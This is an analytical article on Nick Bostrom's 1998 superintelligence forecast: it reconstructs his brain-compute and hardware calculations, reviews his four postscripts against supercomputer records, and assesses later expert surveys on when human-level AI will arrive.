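# The postscripts to Nick Bostrom's "How Long Before Superintelligence?" and his later forecasts

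## What did the 1998 paper forecast, and how did it reach its dates?

Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* sets out a case for expecting superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the 21st century. Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, wrote it in 1997 at the London School of Economics, before his book *Superintelligence* (2014) made him widely known. The *International Journal of Futures Studies* published the paper in 1998, and *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* reprinted it in 2006. Bostrom also kept a copy on his website, where he added four postscripts between October 1998 and March 2008.

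The forecast dates from 1997. In October of that year, Bostrom (1997) announced in the mailing-list message *Genius dogs* that he was writing a paper explaining why superintelligence might well arrive "within 30 or 40 years or sooner", even without nanotechnology. His December draft, Bostrom (1997), already has the same two estimates of the brain's computing power, hardware dates and fifteen-year guess for neuroscience as the 1998 paper. When he revised the draft in October 1998, he expanded the arguments about the brain and about what happens after human-level AI but didn't change the dates.

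Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counts social skills and wisdom among those fields, along with creativity in science. A program that only beats everyone at chess does not qualify. A superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it may or may not be conscious. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things no single person can, but they are not intellects, and they are much worse than one brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

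Bostrom estimates the arrival of superintelligence indirectly. He asks when computers will be as powerful as a human brain, then when neuroscientists will know enough to supply the software, and then argues that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI. Only the hardware step involves substantial calculation.

### How much computing a brain needs

The unit is operations per second, or ops, and a trillion of them make one Tops. Bostrom gets his upper estimate by counting parts of the brain and multiplying:

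10^11 neurons × 5×10^3 synapses per neuron × 10^2 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5×10^17

Bostrom treated each bit as one operation, which gave an estimate of 10^17 ops. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because the brain seems to be very redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together to produce a signal that stands out from the noise. A footnote considered the objection that the exact timing of signals matters. Tracking time to one millisecond instead of ten would multiply the estimate by ten and add three to five years to the date. He left this correction out because his other inputs were, if anything, too high. By June 1999 he was less sure of this upper limit. In the message *Re: Volume of Human-Equivalent Intelligence*, Bostrom (1999) warned that neurons might multiply their incoming signals as well as add them, in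 which case counting synapses would understate the brain's power.

The lower estimate, 10^14 ops, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who started from the retina, the one part of the nervous system that engineers could already imitate. This layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye detects edges and motion, much as robot vision programs do. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The retina makes about a million detections per image and handles ten images a second, so matching it takes about 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up by that factor gives 10^14.

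That is only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. His figure assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without modelling each one. Bostrom accepted this but noted that the shortcut would become available only after human-level AI existed, unless engineers could build such modules without first building a whole brain.

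The step from retina to brain is uncertain, because the choice of scaling method alone changes the answer by a factor of ten or more. Bostrom describes the step as multiplying the computing power of one neuron by the number of neurons, but Moravec scaled by size. With the neuron counts on Moravec's own page (100 million in the retina, 100 billion in the brain), Bostrom's method would give 10^12 ops, which the fastest computer of 1997 could already exceed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he had scaled by neuron count in the 1980s and got 10^13. He switched to volume in the 1990s for the sensible reason that brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones.

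Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, offered one outside check on his estimate of the whole brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a rate equivalent to about 3×10^12 instructions a second, one thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. That may be right, but no independent evidence establishes the fraction.

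Later work has not moved the estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain outside Bostrom's range. Carlsmith (2020) compared four methods of estimation and consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough, given the right software.

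Ellen Jenkins, who criticized a later article by Bostrom, took him to be equating intelligence with processing speed. Bostrom replied in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* that his estimate of the brain's processing power shows only what hardware it would take to replicate human thinking, and that the software seemed the harder problem.

### From operations to years

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who noted in 1965 that the number of circuits on a chip was doubling every year. Bostrom uses the name more loosely, for exponential growth in the computing power that a given sum of money buys. He takes the doubling time to be 18 months, or 12 months based on the most recent data at the time. He starts from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 Tops (1.5×10^12 ops).

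Bostrom gives his dates without showing the calculation. The table below reconstructs it from his inputs by dividing the computing needed by 1.5×10^12, counting the doublings required to grow by that factor, and adding the years those doublings take to December 1997.

| Computing needed | Doublings | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Date if it doubles every 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
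| 10^14 ops (lower estimate) | 6.1 | about 2004 | about 2007 | 2004–2008 |
| 10^17 ops (upper estimate, rounded) | 16.0 | about 2014 | about 2022 | 2015–2024 |
| 2.5×10^17 ops (upper estimate, unrounded) | 17.3 | about 2015 | about 2024 | 2015–2024 |

Recalculating the lower estimate gives the printed date to within a year. The upper one matches only with the unrounded figure of 2.5×10^17, so Bostrom presumably used that and rounded afterwards. The discrepancy changes the date by a year or two at most. The close match shows that the dates are pure extrapolation, with no allowance for anything else.

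Bostrom thought that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or after 2012. Only the dates for his lower estimate, 2004–2008, fall within that limit. For the upper estimate's dates, 2015–2024, he relied on a list of technologies then in development, including extreme ultraviolet light for etching finer circuits, chips with more layers, and large numbers of processors working in parallel. He conceded that studies of what is physically possible cannot be used to predict when it will happen. The later forecast is therefore much less certain than the earlier one, although his conclusion presents the two together as if they were the same kind of forecast.

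Both ranges also refer to the world's best experimental supercomputers, which AI researchers did not have. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years, depending on funding, for them to get machines that powerful. Moravec expected a longer wait because he thought nobody would tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one human when it could be solving physics problems. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. Bostrom and Moravec used the same 10^14 figure and similar doubling times, so most of the gap between their dates comes from different assumptions about who must be able to afford the computer.

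### The software

Bostrom proposed creating the software by copying how the brain learns. He did not think hand-written knowledge bases such as CYC, which a team had been filling with facts and rules for over a decade, were a promising path to superintelligence. A machine with the right learning rules and starting structure could instead learn as a child does, from its surroundings and from human adults. Cameras, microphones and robot limbs could already supply the experience. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that scientists were not very far from knowing them.

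Bostrom worried more about the starting structure, because copying the brain would be hopelessly difficult if every mental ability depended on its own intricate inborn wiring, built up over the whole of evolution. He gave several reasons to doubt that it does. When researchers rerouted visual input into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, the region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex looks much the same from region to region and even from species to species, and the period of brain evolution that set humans apart was too brief to encode much detail in the genes.

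Bostrom made what he called a "wild guess" that neuroscience would need "something like fifteen years", which meant 2012. He supposed that by then researchers might know the brain's basic principles well enough to use them in a computer, without understanding the whole brain. His main support for the number was the pace of the previous fifteen years, since computational neuroscience had hardly existed in 1982. He also expected new instruments and faster computers to help. The evidence about ferrets and Braille bears on how much there is to find out, but not much on how fast anyone will find it. The fifteen years rest on little more than a sense that the field was moving quickly.

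AI's earlier promises and its stall in the 1970s and 1980s were an obvious reason to doubt the forecast. Bostrom blamed the stall on weak hardware. Following Moravec, he pointed out that AI researchers had been limited for decades to machines of about 10^6 ops, which Moravec estimated was roughly the power of an insect's brain, and had got roughly insect-level results. He argued that hardware fit for a human-level mind was now in sight, so this obstacle was going away. This explains why early AI could not have succeeded, but he said less about whether weak hardware was the only obstacle.

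### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI. Human-level AIs would help build better AIs, which would help build even better ones. Funding would rise as the potential benefits became clearer. People cannot copy skills directly from one another, but once one machine had mastered a field, others could copy its program or connection strengths and skip the training. Even without better software, faster chips would double the same AI's speed in 18 months and double it again in the next 18.

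In an *FAQ* entry on superintelligence, Bostrom (1998) uses "weak superintelligence" for a mind with roughly human abilities that runs much faster. The strong kind is also better in quality. He illustrates the difference with a dog's brain, which no amount of speeding up would make equivalent to a human one, though he adds that the line between the two kinds might not be clear-cut. His simplest argument, which needs only better chips, leads to the weak kind, and it is debatable whether a fast but otherwise ordinary mind is "much smarter" than the best human brains. For the strong kind he needs the feedback loop, and he gives its timing only as "soon".

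Bostrom also asked whether people would choose to keep developing AI. He had little doubt that they would up to human level, given the profits and the military uses. He could imagine strong political opposition to going further, since superintelligence might threaten the survival of the human species, but he thought development might well continue even if nobody could guarantee its safety.

### How likely was it supposed to be?

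"Within the first third of the next century" means by about 2033, and Bostrom first gave that date a probability in his last postscript, in 2008. In the body of the paper, he writes that hardware equal to a human brain will "likely" exist before the end of the century's first quarter, but calls it only "not implausible" that neuroscience will supply the principles for the software within fifteen years. He never calls superintelligence by 2033 likely. It requires both the hardware and the software principles, and then the further step from human level, so it must be less probable than the least certain of these on that schedule.

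Bostrom also doesn't explain where the limit of 2033 comes from. Adding the ten-year wait for AI researchers to his latest hardware date, 2024, gives 2034, which is close enough to suggest a connection. But he never does that sum, and the match may be a coincidence.

Bostrom did give a probability in another essay from the time, *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997, last modified in September 1998), which put the chance of superintelligence within 40 years at more than 50%, "possibly much sooner". That period ends in 2037 or 2038, a few years after the paper's horizon, so the figure doesn't show what probability he would have given for 2033. The essay also includes drug-enhanced human brains and combinations of brains with electronics among the possible forms of superintelligence, whereas the paper's timetable covers only machines.

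## What did the four postscripts change?

Bostrom used the postscripts to record new developments and left the dates in the main text unchanged. The first three are mostly about computers. The fourth is six sentences long and deals with the forecast as a whole.

### Postscript I (October 1998)

Bostrom dated the first postscript 25 October 1998, the same day as his revision. The US Department of Energy had ordered a 10 Tops computer from IBM for $85 million, to be installed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2000. He judged this in line with Moore's law, or "possibly slightly more rapid".

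That is about right. Going from 1.5 Tops to 10 requires 2.7 doublings, which would be complete by September 2000 at 12 months per doubling, or by early 2002 at 18 months. The order matched his faster assumption and was more than a year ahead of the slower one. The new machine would also provide nearly four times as much computing per dollar as the 3 Tops machine mentioned in the body of the paper, which was on order for $94 million.

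Bostrom also reported that Irvine Sensors Corporation had found a way to stack chips on top of one another, which allows many more connections between them. He thought this could be very important, because a shortage of connections had held back neural networks built in hardware. In the body of the paper, though, he treats speed as the critical quantity and argues that memory would probably be no harder to supply. Later findings fit his remark about connections better than that argument. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) named memory and the bandwidth between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammalian brains, ahead of raw processing power.

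### Postscript II (August 2000)

On 28 August 2000, Bostrom considered whether progress was still on schedule. He wrote that hardware seemed to be moving "somewhat faster than expected", and that software progress was harder to quantify. His evidence was Blue Gene, a supercomputer that IBM was designing to study how proteins fold. IBM expected it to exceed 10^15 ops and to be ready around 2005. The paper's assumptions implied that supercomputers would reach that speed between 2007 and 2012, so Blue Gene would have arrived about two years before the earliest of those dates.

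Blue Gene did not reach 10^15 operations per second on schedule. In June 2008, the two leading Blue Gene machines were still at 4.8×10^14 and 4.5×10^14, according to HPCwire's *The View from the Top* (2008). A different IBM computer, Roadrunner at Los Alamos, passed 10^15 on 26 May 2008, according to OSTI's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier*. That was three years later than Bostrom expected in 2000, based on IBM's plans, but only about a year later than the faster trend he extrapolated in 1997.

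Postscript II also discussed the meaning of Moore's law. Blue Gene was to get its power by combining a huge number of processors rather than by using dramatically faster ones, so chip speed might stop tracking total computing power. This gave Bostrom a stronger reason to define the law in terms of computing power per dollar, as he already did. In 2000 he added a budget, "say, 100 million dollars", as the amount that matters for guessing when superintelligence will arrive.

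Roadrunner passes this test at 10^15, since *TOP500—Department of Energy's 'Roadrunner' breaks petaflop* puts its price at $100 million. Whether 2020 hardware passes at the upper estimate of 10^17 depends on what one includes in the price. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, lists the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4×10^17 operations a second for about $1 billion, which includes the cost of developing the technology. At that rate, $100 million would buy about 4×10^16, which falls short. But he also lists the V100, an Nvidia processor, at about 10^14 for $10,000. Ten thousand of those would cost $100 million and add up to about 10^18, ignoring the cost of connecting, housing and powering them.

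### Postscript III (October 2005)

By 30 October 2005, Bostrom could report that Blue Gene/L, at 2.6×10^14 ops, had passed the lower estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^14 ops. He did not mention that five years earlier he had expected Blue Gene to be about four times as fast.

Blue Gene/L had passed 10^14 some months before. *NNSA/LLNL supercomputer breaks computing record* (2005) gives its speed that March as 1.35×10^14, early in the paper's window of 2004–2008. TOP500's *November 2005* (2005) ranked it first at 2.8×10^14 and noted that no other system had yet exceeded 10^14. It was used to help maintain the American nuclear arsenal without test explosions. Bostrom had allowed for this situation by adding up to ten years for AI researchers to get comparable machines.

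He also reported new support for the lower estimate. Replicating the early stages of hearing in software had led to an estimate of 10^14 ops for the whole brain, which agreed with Moravec's figure from the retina. He didn't say who made the estimate. The agreement is some evidence for the figure, because the two calculations start from different senses, but both assume that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the early processing of a sense. Carlsmith gives estimates of this type less weight partly for that reason. He adds that some recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest higher numbers, though he considers those even weaker evidence.

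Bostrom wrote that "no dramatic breakthrough" in general artificial intelligence seemed to have occurred in recent years. The paper had blamed AI's earlier failures on weak hardware, so the lack of a breakthrough was hard to explain if 10^14 ops was enough, because hardware that fast now existed. He could have drawn two explanations from the original text. AI researchers did not have Blue Gene/L, and nobody yet knew how to imitate groups of neurons efficiently enough to make do with 10^14 ops. The second explanation makes progress in AI depend on neuroscience. Bostrom said only that neuroscience was proceeding "at a rapid clip", and that much of the paper could now be rewritten to include eight years of new information.

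Postscript III also discusses another route in more detail: uploading, or mapping a particular human brain in three dimensions and running the result on a computer. Bostrom thought mature molecular nanotechnology could make uploading possible, but in 2005 he did not predict when. An upload on a fast computer would at first be a weak superintelligence, which people might then improve into a strong one. Bostrom had already written in the conclusion of the 1997 draft that nanotechnology would most likely lead quickly to superintelligence, but he dropped that claim from the revised conclusion.

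### The Blue Brain calculation

The longest passage in Postscript III is about the Blue Brain project. IBM and the Brain Mind Institute at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, launched it in May 2005. They planned to build an accurate software replica of a neocortical column, a small unit of the cortex, within two to three years. The replica would contain 10,000 neurons with realistic shapes and ion channels, joined by 10^7 to 10^8 synapses, and would run in real time on a computer performing 22.8×10^12 operations a second. Bostrom scaled that speed up to the whole brain and got about 2×10^19 operations a second.

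That figure is too low by a factor of ten, given the paper's own count of 10^11 neurons:

22.8×10^12 ops ÷ 10^4 neurons = 2.3×10^9 ops per neuron

2.3×10^9 ops per neuron × 10^11 neurons = 2.3×10^20 ops

Bostrom's figure of 2×10^19 is consistent with a brain of about 10^10 neurons. He may have dropped a zero or counted only part of the brain, but he doesn't show his working. With the correction, simulating the brain in this much detail takes about three orders of magnitude more computing than the paper's upper estimate and nearly six more than Blue Gene/L could supply. Bostrom wrote two and five.

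Bostrom never turned the number into a date. On the paper's two doubling times, supercomputers would reach 2×10^19 ops between 2021 and 2033, and the corrected 2.3×10^20 between 2025 and 2038. If a brain had to be simulated at this level of detail, the hardware might not be ready until after 2033, the paper's horizon. Bostrom had reason not to worry about this, since in 1997 he had expected greatly simplified neurons to be enough. He valued Blue Brain because, if it succeeded, it would provide "hard evidence of an upper bound" on the computing power that human intelligence needs.

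Twenty years later, nobody has that evidence. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, which biological details a faithful emulation needs is still a central, unresolved question. Researchers have used large clusters of graphics processors to run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but these use simplified neurons, and researchers lack the data to set the models' parameters.

### The hardware forecast against the record

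Readers can check the dates against the TOP500 list, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since the 1990s. It measures speed on Linpack, a benchmark that solves large systems of linear equations. The first machines above each threshold appear in the June 2005, June 2008 and June 2018 lists.

| Threshold | Expected date | First machine above it on the list | Measured speed |
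|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 ops (lower estimate) | 2004–2008 | Blue Gene/L, June 2005 | 1.37×10^14 |
| 10^15 ops | about 2005 (Postscript II) | Roadrunner, June 2008 | 1.03×10^15 |
| 10^17 ops (upper estimate) | 2015–2024 | Summit, June 2018 | 1.22×10^17 |

Both of the paper's own forecasts came true within their predicted windows. The upper one holds even with the unrounded estimate of 2.5×10^17, which Fugaku had exceeded by September 2020. This is a very good result for a calculation based on one starting point and two guesses at the doubling time.

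The pace has slowed, however. From Bostrom's 1.5 Tops in December 1997 to Roadrunner, the top speed doubled about every 13 months. (His starting figure may not come from Linpack, which would shift this a little.) From Roadrunner to Summit, it doubled about every 17 months. The leader in late 2026 is LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that first topped the list in June. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198×10^18, so the top speed has doubled about every 23 months since Summit. Bostrom had warned that Moore's law would lose its predictive power after about 2012, and supercomputer growth did slow at roughly that point, but the machines were already far enough ahead to reach 10^17 anyway. LineShine's speed is about twenty times the paper's rounded upper estimate and about a hundredth of the corrected Blue Brain figure.

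Some of the recent slowdown may be due to chips going to AI data centers instead. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that only 27 systems on the November 2026 list are new, the fewest ever, and *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centers taking up new hardware. The list was a reasonable guide to the best available computing in 1997, when governments bought the biggest machines and AI developers had to wait for physicists to finish using them, but it is a poorer guide now.

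Reaching these thresholds is also less significant than the paper implied. Carlsmith points out that running an AI system takes far less computing than training it. One image classifier he cites uses about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train. On this view, a computer as fast as a brain could run a finished mind but still be much too slow to produce one in a reasonable time. Bostrom's proposal to let machines learn as children do relies on training, yet his hardware dates include no separate allowance for it. Training also partly addresses the difficulty of quantifying software progress, which he noted in Postscript II. If computing and data can produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand, then estimates of what training requires also partly measure the software problem.

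### Where estimates of the brain now stand

The forecast's success also depends on whether 10^14 and 10^17 were the right thresholds, and researchers still disagree about that. Carlsmith's central figure was 10^15 operations a second, but he found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and he thought it less than 10% likely that a computer would need more than 10^21.

Recent papers mostly start from his number or arrive at one close to it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts with 10^15 and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude, on the grounds that brains are unusually efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a central value of 10^16, but warns that estimates in the literature range from 10^15 to 10^17 and that the question "has no canonical answer". The three estimates are not independent,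 because two of them rely on Carlsmith.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, between 8.6×10^16 and 1.72×10^18 operations per second. It allows 1,000 to 10,000 operations each time a neuron fires and assumes that each neuron fires 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the most its recovery time permits. Bostrom assumed an average of 100 signals a second. With his rate, the newer calculation gives between 8.6×10^15 and 8.6×10^16, which is within his range. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from using the maximum firing rate instead of an average one.

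Estimates are much higher for copying a particular brain. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg estimated 10^18 FLOPS for a network of simplified spiking neurons, 10^22 for a model that includes the cells' detailed electrical behaviour, and 10^25 for one that includes their metabolism, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. They expected supercomputers to reach these levels in 2019, 2033 and 2044 at the earliest. Blue Brain's corrected 2.3×10^20 falls between the first two. Nobody knows which level of detail is necessary, but none of these figures refutes the paper's range, because that range was for matching the brain's abilities using whatever shortcuts work.

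### The software date

Bostrom does not revisit his "wild guess" of 2012 as the date for the software principles in any of the postscripts, although that estimate most needed checking. In 2000 he set software aside as hard to quantify. In 2005 he praised the speed of progress in neuroscience without asking whether seven more years would be enough. In March 2008, with four years left, he noted somewhat more interest in artificial general intelligence research but no major breakthrough, and he added no postscript in 2012.

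The guess is still hard to score because Bostrom never described what would count as knowing the brain's basic principles well enough. He didn't say that scientists could copy a brain in detail by 2012, a claim that the gaps Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 would have disproved. His updates were lopsided because he kept checking the part of the forecast that was easy to measure and going well.

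### Postscript IV (March 2008): clarification or retreat?

In the postscript of 12 March 2008, Bostrom put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, "all-things-considered". The paper's abstract had promised to outline the case for believing in superhuman AI within the first third of the century. He explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that one could also outline a case against. He still thought that people should take the possibility seriously, for the reasons in the paper.

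He presented this as a clarification, and the wording of the paper supports him. The words "we will have" appear in the abstract only as part of the claim that the paper outlines a case for believing, and outlining a case for a claim is different from stating how likely it is. Bostrom did not invent this distinction afterwards, because the phrase "outline the case for believing" was already in the December 1997 draft. Neither version gives a probability for 2033, and the figure of more than 50% in his essay from the same period was for a longer horizon.

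Still, a reader might understandably call the fourth postscript a retreat. The paper answers objections to early superintelligence but never sets out the opposing case that Bostrom said one could make. Ten years of progress reports followed. Asking in 2000 whether progress was "still on schedule" treated the dates as a schedule that events were expected to keep. The first three postscripts gave readers no hint that Bostrom might think the forecast more likely wrong than right.

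Readers of the 2006 reprint in *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* got the case without the qualification. The reprint came out two years before Postscript IV, and its abstract, as Bostrom's publisher reproduces it, still has "we will have".

The word "clarification" fits the first half of the postscript better than the second. Bostrom first explains what he meant by "case" in the 1990s, then gives a probability in the present tense, which makes it his view in 2008. He doesn't say what probability he would have given in 1997, so we can't tell from the postscript whether his confidence had fallen. He also doesn't explain the number. Hardware was progressing well, and Roadrunner would pass 10^15 ops less than eleven weeks later, so any doubts he had were presumably about software or the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. On balance, he withdrew no stated prediction, but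 he did correct an impression that his own updates had helped to create.

Later sources reflect the correction to different degrees. The help text of an online forecasting tool hosted on diyhpl.us, which cites the paper as of August 2008, combines the abstract and Postscript IV into a single quotation. It interprets them as a "substantial, but less than 50% chance" by 2033, though of human-level AI, which is an easier target than superintelligence. The *Nick Bostrom* page on the anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI instead logs the abstract as an open prediction with an arrival date of 2033 and leaves out the probability. Its quotation reads "the next [i.e. this] century", but the bracketed words are not in the abstract. Bostrom added them when he quoted himself in Postscript IV, one sentence before he explained that he had not meant the statement as a prediction of that kind.

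## What did Bostrom's surveys of experts find, and how far can they be trusted?

From 2011, Bostrom's published evidence on dates came from asking researchers instead of from calculations about hardware. In two surveys, he and his colleagues asked about HLMI, a machine that can do roughly what people can do, but did not ask for the year of superintelligence. HLMI stood for "human-level machine intelligence" in the first survey and "high-level machine intelligence" in the second.

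### The 2011 poll

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports the first survey, a paper form given to participants at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford on 16 January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom got 35 forms back, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They asked respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being developed, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress.

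The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Nobody gave a year before 2030 for the 50% mark, and about three quarters of those who gave a year chose 2040 or later. Two people's answers implied that HLMI was impossible. The results fit Bostrom's 2008 statement that superintelligence by 2033 was less likely than not, since most of the group thought even an easier milestone would take longer.

The 1998 paper proposed getting the software by copying how the brain learns, but the respondents were split on how closely the first HLMI would follow biology. Of 32 respondents, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, such as an emulated brain, 12 expected a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected a completely artificial one.

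Sandberg and Bostrom called the poll informal and the group self-selected, and advised taking the results "with a large grain of salt". Some participants had come in groups that presumably shared the same views. The poll also asked whether IBM's Watson computer would beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was a 64.5% chance, and Watson won, but a forecast about a quiz show one month ahead is weak evidence that the group's forecasts about 2050 are reliable.

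### The 2012–13 survey

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a larger and more varied sample. They invited four groups between November 2012 and May 2013:

- **PT-AI:** people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most were theorists, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy.
- **AGI:** people who had attended two conferences in Oxford in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence. Most did technical work, and the group was committed to general AI as a research goal.
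- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- **TOP100:** the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search.

The questionnaire defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". Respondents were to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For each of the three probabilities, they chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never". They then estimated how likely it was that there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" within 2 years of HLMI and within 30 years of it. The table gives the median answers.

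| Group | Replies | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

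The AGI group, which supplied 72 of the 170 replies, strongly influenced the combined date of 2040. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. Müller and Bostrom summarize the results as "around 2040-2050", which describes them better than 2040 alone.

The same group raised the combined estimate for superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI to 75%. None of the other groups gave more than 60%, and the most cited researchers (the TOP100) gave 50%. The paper's summary says that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, which overstates the TOP100's view. All four groups thought superintelligence within two years was unlikely. In 1998 Bostrom had argued that superintelligence would follow human-level AI "soon", and the survey supports that only if "soon" can mean decades.

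The change from 2050 in the first survey to 2040 in the second shouldn't be read as growing optimism, because the second survey was about an easier task. Machines had to do "most human professions" as well as a typical human, rather than replace people in "virtually all cognitive tasks". Müller and Bostrom later thought that they should perhaps have specified what "most" meant, since it could refer to most kinds of profession or to the professions that most people work in.

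They also asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Of the respondents, 42% chose algorithms learned from computational neuroscience, the route Bostrom had favoured in 1998, and 37% chose faster hardware. In the AGI group, 46% chose whole brain emulation, but nobody in the TOP100 group did.

### Who answered, and how the replies were counted

About two thirds of the replies came from the two conference groups. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the Oxford ones, so these respondents knew who was running the survey. The invitation also said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which might have discouraged sceptics from replying. Nine in ten of the Greek researchers didn't reply.

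Some people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom sent each of them one questionnaire but counted the reply in each of that person's groups, so the 170 replies came from somewhat fewer than 170 people.

The "never" answers matter more for the dates. Müller and Bostrom left them out of the medians, although "never" is later than any year. At the 50% mark only 7 of 170 ticked it, so including them would barely change the result. At the 90% mark it was 28, or 16.5%. With those 28 counted as the latest answers, the middle of all 170 replies falls at about the 60th percentile of the 142 that gave a year, so the true median is probably later than 2075. (Ticking "never" at 90% doesn't mean thinking HLMI impossible. Someone who gave it an 85% chance of ever arriving would have to tick the same box.)

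Some respondents must also have misread an option or contradicted themselves. Nearly 18% ticked the statement that no method will ever contribute to HLMI, but only 4% said the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and wrote that "any discussion of imminent super–intelligence is misguided". If many non-respondents agreed with him, the survey's dates are too early.

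Müller and Bostrom checked whether the experts who had not responded would have given later dates. They picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the TOP100, and urged them by personal email to reply, which three did. The one from PT-AI gave a 50% date decades later than that group's median. The two from the TOP100 gave much earlier dates than their colleagues, with an average 50% date of 2025, based on the differences that the paper reports. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but admitted that the sample was too small for confidence. The check can hardly detect the problem Dreyfus represents, because anyone who thought the survey worthless could ignore the second email too.

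An older poll, which Müller and Bostrom published in the same paper, shows how much the results depend on the audience and the wording. In 2006, at a Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, the organisers asked for the earliest date when machines would be able to simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence" besides learning. Of 123 people, 41% said more than 50 years, 41% said never, and 19% thought it possible by 2056. The audience included many prominent AI researchers, as the TOP100 did, but the target was much more demanding than doing most jobs.

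The Dartmouth audience also answered a question closely related to Bostrom's guess that neuroscience would supply the principles for the software by about 2012. The question was when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. 18% said that people already did or would within ten years, while half said that it would take a century or more, or would never happen.

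Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had set out to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to get well-founded predictions. Read that way, the survey supports the modest conclusion that in 2012–13 a fair number of the AI researchers who were willing to answer thought HLMI more likely than not by mid-century. Every group's 50% date was 2040 or later, which again agrees with Bostrom's doubt about 2033.

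### Etzioni's counter-poll

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought that Bostrom's surveys had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 the AI researchers' association AAAI polled 193 of its fellows for him. These are people it has honoured for sustained contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the single question, which asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence". Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%:

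| Time until superintelligence | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| 10 to 25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

The poll cited Bostrom's 2014 book for its definition of superintelligence but used the wording of his 1998 paper, which makes it the most direct test of expert opinion on the original forecast. Only six of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence by 2041, so at most six expected it by 2033. But the poll didn't ask for probabilities, so a fellow who chose "more than 25 years" might still have thought there was a real chance of an earlier date.

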